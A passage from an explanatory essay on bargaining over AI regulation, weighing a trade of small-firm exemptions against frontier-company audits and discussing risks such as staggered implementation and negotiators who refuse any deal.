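At least one group would block each addition on its own, but the two together help every group. The trade works because the groups care about different things. The panel gives up a little protection from everyday harm, which it weights at 0.2, for a lot of protection from catastrophe, which it weights at 0.7. The trade also relies on the assumption that the effects of the two additions can be summed, which an analyst would have to check for the real package.

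Amodei's outline already contains a concession of this sort. It would apply only to frontier companies, which partly addresses Sacks's worry about small builders. A fuller trade might offer developers something they want and don't have, such as a fixed deadline after which an auditor's silence counts as approval. Safety advocates would need to decide whether more audits were worth the risk of approval by default.

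One well-known problem with packages is that the people harmed by a trade may have no part in negotiating it. Here, customers of the exempt small firms would face more fraud and bad advice, and only the panel would represent them. Another problem is that the parts of a package may take effect at different times. An exemption can start the day a law passes, while a government may need two years to hire and train auditors, and a later legislature could keep the exemption and cancel the audits. Regulators could guard against this by having the exemption begin only when the audits do.

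Some people also won't trade at all. Casar wants superintelligence outlawed permanently and would presumably reject any package that left it legal. Negotiators could still ask whether such a person would accept a temporary ban with a high bar for lifting it, like the one the Future of Life Institute's letter proposed. A refusal, though, would not show whether the person meant it or was holding out for a better deal.
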